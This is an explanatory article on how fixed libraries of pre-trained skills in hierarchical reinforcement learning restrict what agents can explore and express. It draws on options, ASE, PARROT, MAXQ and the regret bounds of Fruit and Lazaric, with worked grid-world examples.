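# Fixed libraries of pre-trained skills as a limit on what reinforcement learning agents explore

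## Skills, skill libraries and sparse rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. In its simplest form, the agent chooses a small action at every time step, such as a set of joint torques or a move to the next cell of a map. A skill is a reusable behaviour that runs for several time steps once the agent has chosen it. It may come from earlier training or from a programmer. The set of skills that an agent can choose from is its skill library, and the library is fixed, or frozen, if the skills no longer change while the agent learns a new task. Some agents can act only through a fixed library, so its contents limit what they can try and discover.

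### A robot on a grid

Suppose a robot stands on a square grid and one cell is the target. The state is the robot's situation, here the cell it occupies. At each time step the robot takes one of four basic actions (up, down, left or right), and the environment produces a new state and a reward. The reward is 1 when the robot enters the target and 0 otherwise. A reward that is zero almost everywhere is called a sparse reward. Moves can be unreliable. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) used a grid of four connected rooms in which a move goes the intended way with probability 2/3 and otherwise in one of the other three directions. Even then, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A problem with this property is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

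A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high value, and the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V^\pi(s) = E\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots \mid s_t = s, \pi\right]$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step contributes $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, to the return, so a short route to the target yields a higher return than a long one.

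None of this helps a robot that has never reached the target. Until it does, every experience has a reward of 0 and no policy looks better than any other. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, distinguishes two problems that every agent has, which are how to learn from the data it holds and which data to collect. The second is the exploration problem, and sparse rewards make it hard.

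The simplest way to explore is to act at random, but this works badly on a grid because steps in opposite directions cancel out. On an open grid, the root-mean-square distance from the start after $n$ random moves is $\sqrt{n}$, so a typical distance of 30 cells takes about 900 moves and a distance of 100 cells takes 10,000. The robot must also land on one particular cell among the many at that distance. A straight run of ten cells in a given direction happens by chance about once in a million attempts ($4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$).

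Researchers commonly use two measures of how quickly a random walk explores an environment. *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (2019) uses the cover time, the number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state, and shows that lowering it also lowers the expected number of steps to an unknown rewarding state. *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the diffusion time, the expected number of random steps between two randomly chosen states. *Option Discovery in the Absence of Rewards with Manifold Analysis* (2020) maps visit counts in small mazes and shows that the random walk visits states near the start most often.

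Random exploration works less well for jointed bodies than in grids, because each basic action is a set of torques, and random torques mostly make the body twitch. Florensa, Duan and Abbeel (2017), in *Stochastic Neural Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, let a simulated swimming robot act on random noise for one million steps. It stayed within two units of its starting point along each axis, which was not far enough to reach the first reward in most of the tasks they had in mind.

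### Options

Skills that last longer than a single step can make sparse rewards easier to find. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) gives the example of a robot that is rewarded for taking a cake from a table. If the robot has a skill for getting to the table, one exploratory choice covers most of the distance. Without that skill, it has to find the entire sequence of joint movements by chance. The skill also makes it easier to work out which decision led to the reward, because the robot made only a couple of decisions.

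The standard formal version of a skill is the option, which Sutton and his co-authors defined as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The start set $I$ contains the states in which the agent may begin the option. The policy $\pi$ picks basic actions while the option runs. The stopping rule $\beta$ gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there. When the agent chooses an option in a state $s_t \in I$, the option's policy picks an action and the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$. The option ends there with probability $\beta(s_{t+1})$. Otherwise, its policy picks another action, and this repeats until the option ends and the agent chooses again.

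Sutton and colleagues give the example of an option for opening a door. Its start set is the states in which there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and its stopping rule ends the option once the door is open. Because of the start set, the policy does not have to be defined for rooms without doors. In the basic definition, the stopping rule depends only on the current state, so it cannot end an option after, say, fifty steps. A small extension allows this by letting $\pi$ and $\beta$ depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

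An agent that uses options has policies at two levels. The low-level policy is the $\pi$ inside an option, the controller that outputs torques or moves. The high-level policy chooses which option to run next. A flat agent has a single policy, which chooses a basic action at every time step.

A basic action is itself an option that can start wherever the action is available and always stops after one step. A designer can therefore include the basic actions in the library alongside the longer skills, or leave them out. An agent with all of them in its library can still do anything a flat agent can. Leaving them out may remove some behaviour from the expressible policies, which are all the ways of behaving that choices from the library can produce.

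### Decisions of varying length

Sutton and his co-authors built eight options for their four-room grid, two for each room. Each option takes the robot from anywhere in its room to one of the room's two hallways. This may take one step from a cell beside the hallway and many more from the far corner, plus a few extra when the robot moves in the wrong direction. An agent that chooses among these options therefore makes its decisions at uneven intervals, so an ordinary MDP, which assumes a fixed time step, no longer describes its problem.

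In a semi-Markov decision process, or SMDP, actions take varying amounts of time. Sutton and colleagues state as a theorem that, for any MDP and any set of options on it, choosing only among those options and running each one to its end is an SMDP. An SMDP needs a set of states, a set of actions, an expected discounted reward for each state-action pair, and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. The theorem holds because the options serve as the actions, and the reward and the distribution exist: once an option starts in a given state, nothing that happened earlier affects where it will end, how long it will take or how much reward it will collect.

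The theorem matters because learning methods for SMDPs already existed. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,o)$ of how good it is to start option $o$ in state $s$. When the option ends in state $s'$ after $k$ time steps, having collected discounted reward $r$, the agent makes the update

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

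where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Apart from having options in place of actions, the only change from the flat version is the exponent $k$. It charges the option for the time it used: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a state worth 1 at the end of a six-step option counts for about 0.53 at the beginning. The update does not look at anything that happened inside the option. As far as this kind of learning goes, a skill is a sealed unit.

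In the four rooms, the hallway options made planning much faster when the target was a hallway. Planning with basic actions spread knowledge of the target outward by one cell per sweep of the calculation, while planning with the hallway options gave every cell an accurate value after two sweeps. Sutton and his co-authors point out that this case favors the options. When the target was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not fully solve the task.

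When an agent uses skills, its learning time can be measured in two easily confused units. *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (Fruit and Lazaric, 2017) counts decision steps, the moments at which the agent starts an option, separately from time steps, and calls an option's duration its holding time. An agent whose skills each last 500 time steps makes only 2,000 decisions in a million time steps, so its learning can look fast when measured in decisions and slow when measured in time steps. For a real robot, the decision count can be misleading because wear and battery use depend on time steps.

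### Train first, then freeze

The hallway options were provided in advance. Writing options by hand is unappealing for a body with many joints, so the usual procedure has two stages, as the swimming robot illustrates.

In the first stage, Florensa and colleagues put the robot in an empty space and rewarded it for speed in any direction. A single neural network learned all the skills together. At the start of each run, the training program drew a code $z$ at random from a small set and gave it to the network as an extra input, which stayed constant until the run ended. To discourage the network from behaving the same way under every code, the program also gave the robot a bonus proportional to $\log \hat{p}(z \mid c)$, where $c$ is the patch of ground the robot was on and $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability of the code given that patch. The bonus is highest when the robot's position identifies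 the active code. The robot learned to move forwards under some codes and backwards or sideways under others.

In the second stage, the researchers froze the network and trained a separate high-level policy, the manager, for each new task. The manager picks one code, keeps it for a fixed number of steps and then picks again. It receives the full state, including the new task's walls and targets, and the task's reward changes only the manager.

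The skills change where the robot goes even before the manager has learned anything. When Florensa and his co-authors gave the robot a new random code every 500 steps for a million steps, it roamed over an area plotted on axes from −30 to 30, compared with a box of ±2 for random torques. Its state coverage, the number of different situations an agent visits, was therefore far greater. These plots show single runs and leave out the experience used to train the skills. Klissarov and his co-authors warn that finding good skills can take more data and computation than solving the task with a flat agent, and that the effort is worthwhile mainly if many later tasks use the skills.

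Pre-trained skills don't have to be frozen. Florensa and his co-authors note that the skills could be trained further together with the manager, but they left that for later because frozen skills were good enough for their tasks. Other methods revise the skills continually. The advantage of the two-stage version is that the same fixed set of skills serves many tasks.

### Four kinds of skill

Skills differ in what the high-level policy has to output in order to pick one.

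When options are discrete, the high-level policy picks one from a list. The eight hallway options, for example, are separate controllers, each with its own start set and stopping rule.

A latent skill is a vector of numbers that a trained network turns into actions. The swimmer's codes are a simple case, since there were only a few and the manager could pick only one at a time. In other systems the vector varies continuously, and Klissarov and colleagues describe designs in which nearby vectors give similar behaviour. A library of that sort contains infinitely many skills even when it is frozen.

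A goal-reaching skill takes a description of the desired outcome as input. On the grid, a single trained network could take any cell as its goal and move the agent there, and the high-level policy would choose the goal by outputting its coordinates. The skill usually stops when the agent reaches the goal or time runs out.

The last kind is a hand-written routine with settings. Sutton and his co-authors mention a controller that moves a robot arm to particular joint angles and stops when the arm is close enough or something unexpected has happened. If the programmer leaves the target angles and the tolerance open, the high-level policy has to choose those numbers as well as the routine. The same code can then have very different effects depending on the settings.

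The kinds overlap in practice. Some papers use "skill" to mean the behaviour, and others only the vector that selects it.

### From macro-operators to language models

The idea is older than modern reinforcement learning, going back at least to the STRIPS-style planners of the early 1970s. These programs search for a sequence of operators that leads from the present situation to a goal. They could store a useful sequence as a macro-operator and reuse it as a single step. A macro-operator is cruder than an option because it runs through its list of actions whatever happens in between, while an option's policy reacts to each new state. Storing too many macro-operators also slowed the search, an early form of a problem that still exists.

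Several groups brought the idea into reinforcement learning in the 1990s, and Klissarov and colleagues review the main approaches. In feudal reinforcement learning (1993), a manager sets subgoals and rewards the workers below it for reaching them. In MAXQ (1998), the designer lays out a hierarchy of subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. Hierarchies of abstract machines (1997) are perhaps the closest precedent for a fixed library that restricts what an agent can do. The designer writes a partial program, which might require a robot to carry any object it picks up to a door but leave open which object to pick up. The agent then learns the best behaviour the program allows.

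Options followed in 1999, and much of the later research has been about how to find good ones. One early approach was to look for bottlenecks, such as doorways, that successful attempts pass through and failed ones miss. Another approach, which includes the cover-time and Laplacian papers, derives options from the map of which states lead to which. In their overview, Klissarov and his co-authors group current methods by whether they derive skills from the agent's own experience, stored datasets, or foundation models such as large language models. When foundation models are used, a skill may be labelled with code or an English sentence, and a language model may choose which skill to use. Klissarov and his co-authors also acknowledge that researchers still do not agree on what makes a set of skills good.

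For an agent with a fixed set of skills, that disagreement raises three more practical questions, one of which is what the agent explores. Skills do not always widen the search. In *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, the first few options (skills) added to the basic actions made exploration worse than a random walk, and only a larger set made it much better. In a grid of four rooms, options that run from doorway to doorway keep pulling the agent away from the corners.

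Fixed skills can also limit what an agent learns. Klissarov et al. imagine a robot with a pre-trained door-opening skill that encounters a stuck door needing an unusual push and jiggle. A flat agent could in principle learn the movement, though slowly, while an agent with only the rigid skill may never get through.

People can review a log such as "reach the stairs, descend to the first floor" much more easily than a record of forces at the joints, and Klissarov and his co-authors suggest that people could correct an agent at that level. They add that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. A skill's label also doesn't show what the robot will do if somebody is standing between it and the stairs.

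## What a fixed skill library rules out

An agent that chooses among skills still issues one basic action at every time step. Sutton and colleagues use this fact to translate between the two levels: a high-level policy $\mu$ over a set of options determines an ordinary policy over basic actions, which they write as $\text{flat}(\mu)$. The expressible policies of a library $O$ are everything this translation can produce:

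$$\Pi(O) = \{\,\text{flat}(\mu) : \mu \text{ chooses only options in } O\,\}$$

While the library is frozen, learning changes only $\mu$. The agent can therefore search inside $\Pi(O)$ but can't leave it, whatever the reward.

When written as flat policies, some policies in this set depend on the agent's recent history as well as its current state. For example, a robot may cross a cell heading east on its way to one hallway, and later cross the same cell heading north because it is running a different option. This extra freedom doesn't raise the best achievable value, because an MDP always has an optimal policy that chooses among basic actions using only the current state. A predefined set of options may exclude that policy, as Klissarov and colleagues note.

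### Counting the action sequences

Suppose the robot's moves on the grid always succeed and it has 100 time steps. With four basic actions, it can produce $4^{100}$ action sequences, or about $10^{60}$. If the basic actions are replaced with four skills, each of which moves the robot five cells in one direction, the robot makes only 20 choices and can produce $4^{20}$ sequences, or about $10^{12}$. The skills rule out roughly $10^{48}$ sequences for each one they allow, including every route that turns after three cells.

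This count is correct only if each skill always issues the same five actions. If a skill reacts to the state, one choice can lead to many different action sequences, and $4^{20}$ is then only the number of ways the robot can choose its skills.

Adding the four basic actions to the library as one-step skills brings back all $4^{100}$ sequences, since the robot can pick one-step skills a hundred times in a row. In fact it now has more to search through than a flat agent. The number of ways to fill $n$ steps with one-step and five-step choices satisfies

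$$N(n) = 4N(n-1) + 4N(n-5)$$

with $N(0) = 1$ and $N(n) = 0$ for negative $n$. This gives about $2.3 \times 10^{60}$ for 100 steps, some 45% more than $4^{100}$, because the robot can produce a straight run in several ways.

The long skills still change which paths the robot is likely to try. If it picks at random among all eight skills, it makes a ten-cell run to the right about once in 64 attempts, compared with about once in a million for an agent that picks among only the four basic actions. But a ten-step zigzag of alternating right and down moves takes ten one-step choices, each with probability 1/8 instead of 1/4, so it is 1,024 times less likely than with basic actions alone. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, notes that once all the basic actions are in the library, it is hard to prove anything about how much the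 other skills speed up learning, and they may slow it down.

The sequences an agent can produce also depend on when it may choose again. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better by interrupting a skill partway than by running it to its end. If the robot may stop a five-step skill after any step, the same four long skills alone can produce all $4^{100}$ sequences.

### Actions, states and outcomes

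These numbers describe only the actions the agent searches through. A library might also limit which states the agent visits and which outcomes it causes, but a limit on actions doesn't imply either of those limits.

On an open grid, each of the four five-step skills ends on a cell whose horizontal and vertical distances from the start are both multiples of five, which is one cell in 25. The robot also crosses the cells in between, so it can visit 9 cells in every 25. With a library that keeps only one action sequence in $10^{48}$, the robot can therefore still reach more than a third of the grid.

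Walls increase the share of cells the robot can visit. In a room 12 cells wide, a robot that starts in column 0 and heads right stops in columns 5 and 10, then runs into the wall in column 11. On the way back it stops in columns 6, 1 and 0. Because the walls shift its stopping points, the robot can visit 108 of the 144 cells if the room is also 12 cells deep. The library is the same as on the open grid, so knowing the skills alone isn't enough to determine which states are out of reach.

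Agents can also reach states by chance that they never aim for. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell describe a simple program that makes a robot "repeatedly choose right or down", which eliminates every policy that chooses up or left. In their example world, however, a move goes in an unintended perpendicular direction 20% of the time, so a robot that chooses right sometimes goes up. If these slips are equally likely to go to either side, a robot that chooses right 20 times on open ground will move up at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

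Skills that use every basic action can still leave parts of an environment unexplored. One of Parr and Russell's routines follows walls to get around obstacles, but it fails on obstacles that are concave in the direction of travel. A robot with only that routine might use all four basic actions and still never see what lies behind such an obstacle.

Outcomes depend on the surroundings as well as on the agent. Five moves to the right are harmless in an empty corridor but may break a vase that somebody has left in the way. *ASE* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a simulated humanoid that carries a sword and a shield. Its low-level policy receives only the configuration and motion of its own body, so it has no information about other objects. When the researchers trained a high-level policy to knock over a target, the character ran up to it and struck it with the sword. The running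 and the sword swing came from the library, while the high-level policy determined where and when to use them so that the target fell.

### Hard and soft limits

A limit is hard if no choice the agent can make produces the behaviour, and soft if some choice does but the agent is unlikely to make it. For the grid robot, the four long skills put a hard limit on zigzags, and adding the basic actions makes it soft. Latent skills are more difficult to classify because nobody can list infinitely many codes to see which behaviours are missing.

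ASE only allows codes that lie on a sphere of radius one. Peng and colleagues trained its low-level policy on 187 motion clips, about half an hour of movement in total, with a two-part reward. One part was high when a classifier could not tell the character's movement from the clips. The other, like the swimming robot's bonus, was high when the movement identified the active code. For each new task, a high-level policy picks a code of 64 numbers six times a second. It may output a vector of any length, but the program divides the vector by its length before passing it to the low-level policy. Peng and colleagues wanted a bounded set because codes far from those used in training can produce unnatural motion.

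The sphere also limits the movements. The low-level network is a continuous function, so for any given body state, the average joint targets it can output form a bounded set. No high-level policy can make the network output average targets outside that set.

It is much harder to find out exactly which behaviours a skill library rules out, and the motion clips are a poor guide. None of them shows a character getting up from the ground, yet the character learned to do so because about a tenth of its training runs began in a random fallen position. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that the policy does not capture the full variety of the clips. A sequence of skills can also contain behaviour that its designers tried to keep out of each skill. Peng and colleagues trained every code to give natural movement, but found that the character can jitter when the high-level policy changes codes abruptly.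 They added a small reward for natural-looking motion to reduce this.

Policies trained from scratch scored higher than ASE on four of the five test tasks, often by using wild movements that propelled the character faster. This is consistent with the library ruling out some rewarding behaviour, but ASE would also have scored lower if its high-level policy had failed to find the best sequence of codes.

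In *Parrot* (2020), Singh, Liu and colleagues wanted the agent to keep full control over its actions. Their system uses a frozen network that takes a code $z$ and a camera image $s$ and outputs one action $a = f(z; s)$ for a simulated robot arm. The high-level policy picks a new code at every time step, so each code selects a single action rather than a longer behaviour. The network is a normalizing flow, which is invertible, so every action, including an unsafe one, has a code $z = f^{-1}(a; s)$. A variational autoencoder, another common way to learn codes, does not guarantee this. *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had already used invertible networks so that a higher layer could undo anything a lower layer did.

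Freezing PARROT's network therefore leaves every action available but changes how likely the agent is to try each one. Suppose that for some image the network computes $a = 0.1z$ in one dimension, and that the untrained high-level policy draws $z$ from a standard normal distribution. The action 0.1 requires $z = 1$, which is a common draw. The action 1 requires $z = 10$, and a random draw exceeds 10 only about once in $10^{23}$ times, so the agent will almost certainly never try that action by chance.

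Singh and colleagues ran into this kind of limit when they trained the network only on examples of grasping. The agent's success on later pick-and-place tasks stayed close to zero. They suspect that the missing action was opening the gripper, which the grasping data never contained. A network trained on pick-and-place examples worked well for grasping. Flat agents without any earlier data also failed on this study's sparse rewards, so the result does not show that the grasping network was worse than nothing. Still, if an agent can in theory open its gripper but never learns to during the experiment, it is as limited over that period as an agent that can't.

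The soft limit seems to leave the agent room to improve that a hard one may not. In the same study, a method built on a variational autoencoder started with a success rate similar to PARROT's but levelled off much earlier. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to PARROT's invertible network, which they say let the agent improve well beyond its starting behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and each curve averages about three training runs.

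A designer can exclude an action under an invertible network only by restricting the codes. In the one-dimensional example, a rule that $z$ must stay between −3 and 3 makes every action beyond ±0.3 impossible. A programmer who clips the codes to keep the numbers manageable imposes the same hard limit, perhaps without noticing. *Let Offline RL Flow* (2022) deliberately modifies a flow's latent space so that an agent learning from stored data stays conservative without a separate penalty. *APC-RL* (2026) instead loosens the restriction by adding a policy that works directly with basic actions alongside several flow networks, much like putting the one-step skills back into the grid robot's library.

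### Noise in the low-level policy

Random noise complicates ASE's hard limit. The low-level network outputs an average action, and the policy draws the actual action from a normal distribution around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. Because a normal distribution gives some probability to every range of values, no range of joint targets is strictly impossible under any code while the noise is on.

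The noise rarely produces large deviations. It pushes any given one of the 31 numbers that make up an action at least 0.2 above its average, which is four standard deviations, in about three of every 100,000 steps. The probability that it does so five steps in a row is about $3 \times 10^{-23}$. A small deviation can still matter when the body is close to losing its balance, so the noise may have a larger effect on the states the character visits than on its actions.

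The high-level policy also has no control over the noise. If a rare deviation earns a reward, the policy can learn to pick the preceding code more often, but the deviation remains just as rare each time that code is picked. The agent can therefore perform the forbidden action by accident, but it can't learn to perform it reliably. The limit works well for restricting what the agent learns, but it is weaker when a designer needs a certain action never to occur.

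Peng and colleagues do not say whether this noise stays on while the high-level policy learns. If the low-level policy always uses the average action, the hard limit holds. Noise in the high-level policy does not change the limit, because the program puts every code back on the sphere.

### Hierarchies of machines

Parr and Russell deliberately restricted the agent's policies with hierarchies of abstract machines. Each machine is a partial program with four kinds of internal state, in which it performs an action, calls another machine, makes a choice or stops. Any way of making the choices gives a policy consistent with the machines, so the set of consistent policies plays the same role as $\Pi(O)$.

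The example world had about 3,600 states, with hallways, obstacles and a single rewarding goal. At the top of the hierarchy, the agent chose one of four directions at each intersection or corner. A machine for that direction then moved it down the hallway and, at each obstacle, gave it a choice of four strategies. Two backed away from the obstacle and two followed the wall. Backing away worked on every obstacle in this world but could waste time, while wall-following failed on the concave ones, and the agent could learn which kind to use at each obstacle because it had both.

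Parr and Russell proved that this restriction leaves an ordinary learning problem. They pair each state of the machines with each state of the world, then drop the pairs where the agent has no choice to make. The result is a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), and its optimal solution is the best policy the machines allow. The guarantee covers only policies the machines allow, so it doesn't bound how much reward the agent would gain without the machines.

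The restriction made learning much faster in the experiment. Q-learning with basic actions needed 9,000,000 iterations to reach the level that the restricted agent reached after 270,000, and after 20,000,000 iterations it still performed worse than the restricted agent. The unrestricted agent could in principle have done at least as well, since the policies available to it included an optimal one. Parr and Russell attribute the speedup to the knowledge they put into the machines, and a programmer who knew less about the obstacles might have written a hierarchy that ruled out every good route.

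### The best policy and the best parts

Even among the policies the library allows, an agent may not find the best one, because skills that are each good at their own job can combine badly. Dietterich's distinction between hierarchical and recursive optimality, made for MAXQ's hierarchy of learned subtasks, covers this case. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward of all the policies the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Recursive optimality is weaker because it ignores what happens after a subtask ends.

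In Dietterich's example, a robot in the left of two rooms must reach a goal in the right room. Two doors connect the rooms, and each move gives a reward of −1. One subtask is to leave the left room, and the other is to reach the goal from the right room. The goal is two moves away from just beyond the upper door and six moves away from just beyond the lower door.

Suppose the robot is two moves from the lower exit and four from the upper. Both exits are equally good for the subtask of leaving the room, so its best policy takes the nearer one. The whole trip then takes $2 + 6 = 8$ moves, compared with $4 + 2 = 6$ through the upper exit. The hierarchy allows the shorter route, and a hierarchically optimal policy takes it. The recursively optimal policy does not, even though both of its parts are optimal for their own subtasks.

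The programmer can fix this by giving the leaving subtask a final reward of −2 at the upper exit and −6 at the lower one. These are the true values of the two exits, and the robot now prefers the upper one. But the values depend on where the goal is, so if the goal moves, the robot may go the wrong way under the same rewards.

Badly chosen end conditions can trap the robot in an endless loop, which is worse than a detour. Dietterich considers a version in which the robot can also move west and the subtask for the right room ends either at the goal or at a door. From most cells a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot leaves the right room, then leaves the left room, and keeps moving between the two forever.

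People settle for recursive optimality because it lets the agent learn each subtask without knowing where it will be used, which makes the result easier to reuse. Designers of skill libraries also want reusable skills, but freezing the library makes the early choice permanent. If the robot learns to leave by the nearest door and the researchers then freeze that skill, no high-level policy can make the skill take the upper door from the cell in the example. The theory for fixed options guarantees that learning converges to the best policy the library allows, and that policy now takes eight moves from that cell.

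Giving each door its own skill avoids the problem, as the hallway options in the four-room grid do. Dietterich suggests making several copies of a subtask with different final rewards and having the agent learn which to choose. Either solution makes the library larger, so the agent has more skills to try before it finds the first reward.

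## When fixed skills make exploration cheaper

An agent loses reward for as long as it uses a library that leaves out the best policy. The library may still be worth having if it greatly shortens exploration. Theorists compare the two effects by expressing both as regret, the reward an agent misses because it has to learn.

### Regret and diameter

Let $\rho^*$ be the highest average reward per time step that any policy can earn. If the agent collects rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_T$ in its first $T$ steps, its regret is

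$$\Delta(T) = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

If the best policy earns 0.05 per step and the agent has collected a total reward of 30 after 1,000 steps, its regret is $50 - 30 = 20$. Regret stops growing, apart from chance fluctuations, once the agent has found the best policy, but it keeps growing at a steady rate if the agent settles for a worse one.

Exploration takes longer when the agent needs more time to travel between states. The diameter of a problem is the longest expected travel time between any two states, when the agent uses the fastest policy for each trip. On an open grid of $d$ by $d$ cells where moves always succeed, the longest trip is between opposite corners and takes $2d - 2$ steps, or 798 steps if $d = 400$. An agent that is unsure about a distant cell may have to travel that far to try an action there.

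Skills can increase the diameter. A robot that overshoots a cell has to turn round and try again, so even a trip to a neighbouring cell may take many steps. The diameter is measured in time steps, not decisions, so a trip made of two very long skills is still long.

### The bound, term by term

Fruit and Lazaric analysed UCRL-SMDP, an algorithm for an agent that learns with a fixed set of skills. For every state and skill, the algorithm estimates the reward, the duration and the state in which the skill will end, each with a margin of error. It then assumes the most favourable values within those margins and follows the policy that would be best if they were true, a strategy called optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the assumed values are wrong, following the policy produces the data that corrects them.

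Suppose the agent has made $n$ decisions, which took $T_n$ time steps, and no skill can run for longer than $T_{\max}$ steps. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its regret is at most

$$c\,R_{\max}\left(D_O\sqrt{S_O} + T_{\max}\right)\sqrt{S_O\,|O|\,n\,\log(n/\delta)} \;+\; T_n\left(\rho^* - \rho^*_O\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step.

Everything before the plus sign is the loss due to exploration. $D_O$ is the diameter for an agent that can move only by using the library, $S_O$ is the number of states where a skill can start or end, and $|O|$ is the number of skills. A bigger library therefore increases this loss, and so do skills that make some trips slow. Apart from the logarithm, the loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions double it. Long skills help because the agent makes fewer decisions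 in the same time. They also increase $T_{\max}$, but it is added to the diameter term rather than multiplied by it, so uncertainty about how long skills last adds fairly little to the loss.

The rest of the bound is the reward lost by restricting the agent to policies its library can express, where $\rho^*_O$ is the best average reward among those policies. Suppose a robot repeats the same trip for a reward of 1 each time, and its library makes it spend eight moves on a trip that takes six with basic actions. It loses $1/6 - 1/8$, or about 0.042, per step, and learning cannot reduce this loss. A better proof cannot remove the term either, because Fruit and Lazaric prove that the split is an equality, and the same term appears in their lower bound, which is the regret no algorithm can avoid on the hardest problems. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) uses the split to argue for a larger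 choice of skills, since a handful may not be expressive enough.

### When the flat agent catches up

The reward lost to exploration grows roughly with the square root of time, while the reward lost by restricting the agent to the library grows linearly. If the library permanently lowers the reward an agent can earn, even slightly, that agent will eventually fall behind a flat agent that keeps improving.

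As an illustration with made-up constants, let the regret after $T$ steps be $100\sqrt{T}$ for a flat agent and $50\sqrt{T} + 0.01T$ for an agent with skills. After one million steps the flat agent's regret is 100,000 and the other agent's is 60,000. The skills have their largest lead, 62,500, at 6.25 million steps. The two regrets are equal when

$$50\sqrt{T} = 0.01T, \qquad \sqrt{T} = 5{,}000, \qquad T = 25{,}000{,}000$$

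From then on the flat agent is ahead. After 100 million steps its regret is 1 million, compared with 1.5 million for the agent with skills.

If the permanent loss per step is ten times smaller, 0.001 instead of 0.01, the flat agent needs a hundred times as long to catch up, or 2.5 billion steps. A loss that small hardly matters if training stops after ten million steps.

### Skills that move up to $m$ cells

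Fruit and Lazaric also looked for a case where skills reduce the amount of exploration needed without reducing performance. They used a $d$ by $d$ grid with the target in a corner. When the robot leaves the target, it receives a reward and the environment moves it to another cell at random. Four skills replace the four basic actions. Each skill moves the robot in one direction and is equally likely to stop after any number of cells from 1 to $m$, so it lasts $(m+1)/2$ steps on average. Near a wall, the maximum drops to the number of cells left.

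A robot heading for the corner can't overshoot it, so the best policy stays expressible and the permanent loss is zero. The robot still has four choices in every cell and can still stop anywhere. The bound therefore changes only because the robot makes fewer decisions, which multiplies the exploration term by about $\sqrt{2/(m+1)}$, and because the diameter increases.

The increase comes from cells in the middle of the grid. Once the robot is within $m$ cells of its destination along one axis, each skill stops in the right place with probability $1/m$, so the robot needs $m$ attempts on average, at $(m+1)/2$ steps each. Over both axes, this adds at most $m(m+1)$ steps to a trip.

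Fruit and Lazaric combine the two effects into an approximate ratio between the bound with skills and the bound without them:

$$\left(1 + \frac{2m^2}{d}\right)\sqrt{\frac{2}{m+1}}$$

A value below 1 favours the skills. For a grid of 400 by 400 cells, the ratio is about 0.62 at $m = 7$, 0.93 at $m = 20$ and 2.0 at $m = 40$. But the last simplification in the derivation is loose and overstates the increase in the diameter by up to about four times. Without it, the same argument gives much better results for long skills:

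| Longest move $m$ | Diameter, at most | Approximate ratio | Ratio before the last simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 854 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1,218 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 2,438 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The skills lower the tighter version of the bound until $m$ reaches about 60. Both versions have a best skill length, which according to Fruit and Lazaric grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

These ratios compare upper bounds on regret, not measured performance, so an agent with the lower bound may still do worse in practice. Fruit and Lazaric argue that the comparison is fair because they derive both bounds in the same way, which should make them similarly loose. In their experiments on a 20 by 20 grid, agents with very long skills had more regret than an agent with basic actions. Across grids of different sizes, the measured ratio fell as $m$ increased, reached a minimum below 1, and then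 rose above 1. Larger grids had lower minimums and longer best skills. The measured ratios were always below the calculated ones and reached their minimum at the same $m$. Fruit and Lazaric plot these results without listing the values. The tighter calculated ratio for a 20 by 20 grid is lowest at $m = 3$, where it is about 0.93, so by this calculation skills reduce regret only slightly on a grid of that size.

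The favourable comparison also requires every skill to have a maximum duration. If a skill can pass through the same state twice, as the hallway options can when moves slip, its duration has no upper limit. The bound for skills then gains an extra factor that grows slowly with the number of decisions, and it eventually becomes worse than the bound for basic actions. Fruit and Lazaric leave open whether this is a weakness of skills or only of their proof.

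### Skills that move exactly $m$ cells

Random stopping keeps exploration efficient on this grid, although it looks wasteful. If each skill instead always moved exactly $m$ cells unless it hit a wall, the robot could still reach the target by a shortest route from anywhere, because the wall would cut the last move short. The skills could therefore still express the best policy, and the permanent loss would still be zero.

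Yet the robot may now be unable to stop in the cell next to it. As with the five-cell moves on the open grid, it can stop in only one cell in every $m^2$. To reach any other cell, it has to go to the target and be placed in a new cell by the environment, which gives it the right set of stopping points with probability $1/m^2$. Fruit and Lazaric give an upper bound of $D(1 + m^2)$ on the diameter, where $D$ is the diameter with basic actions. At $m = 20$ on the 400 by 400 grid, this bound is about 320,000 steps, compared with 1,218 for skills that move up to 20 cells. Walls add some stopping points, but for $m \geq 3$ there are always some pairs of cells that the robot can't travel between without a restart.

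A robot needs those trips only because it is still learning the best policy and has to go back to particular cells to find out what each skill does there. With exact moves, the ratio of the bounds is about 3.5 at $m = 2$, and no larger $m$ brings it below 1. The fact that a library contains the best policy therefore doesn't show that an agent will find it quickly.

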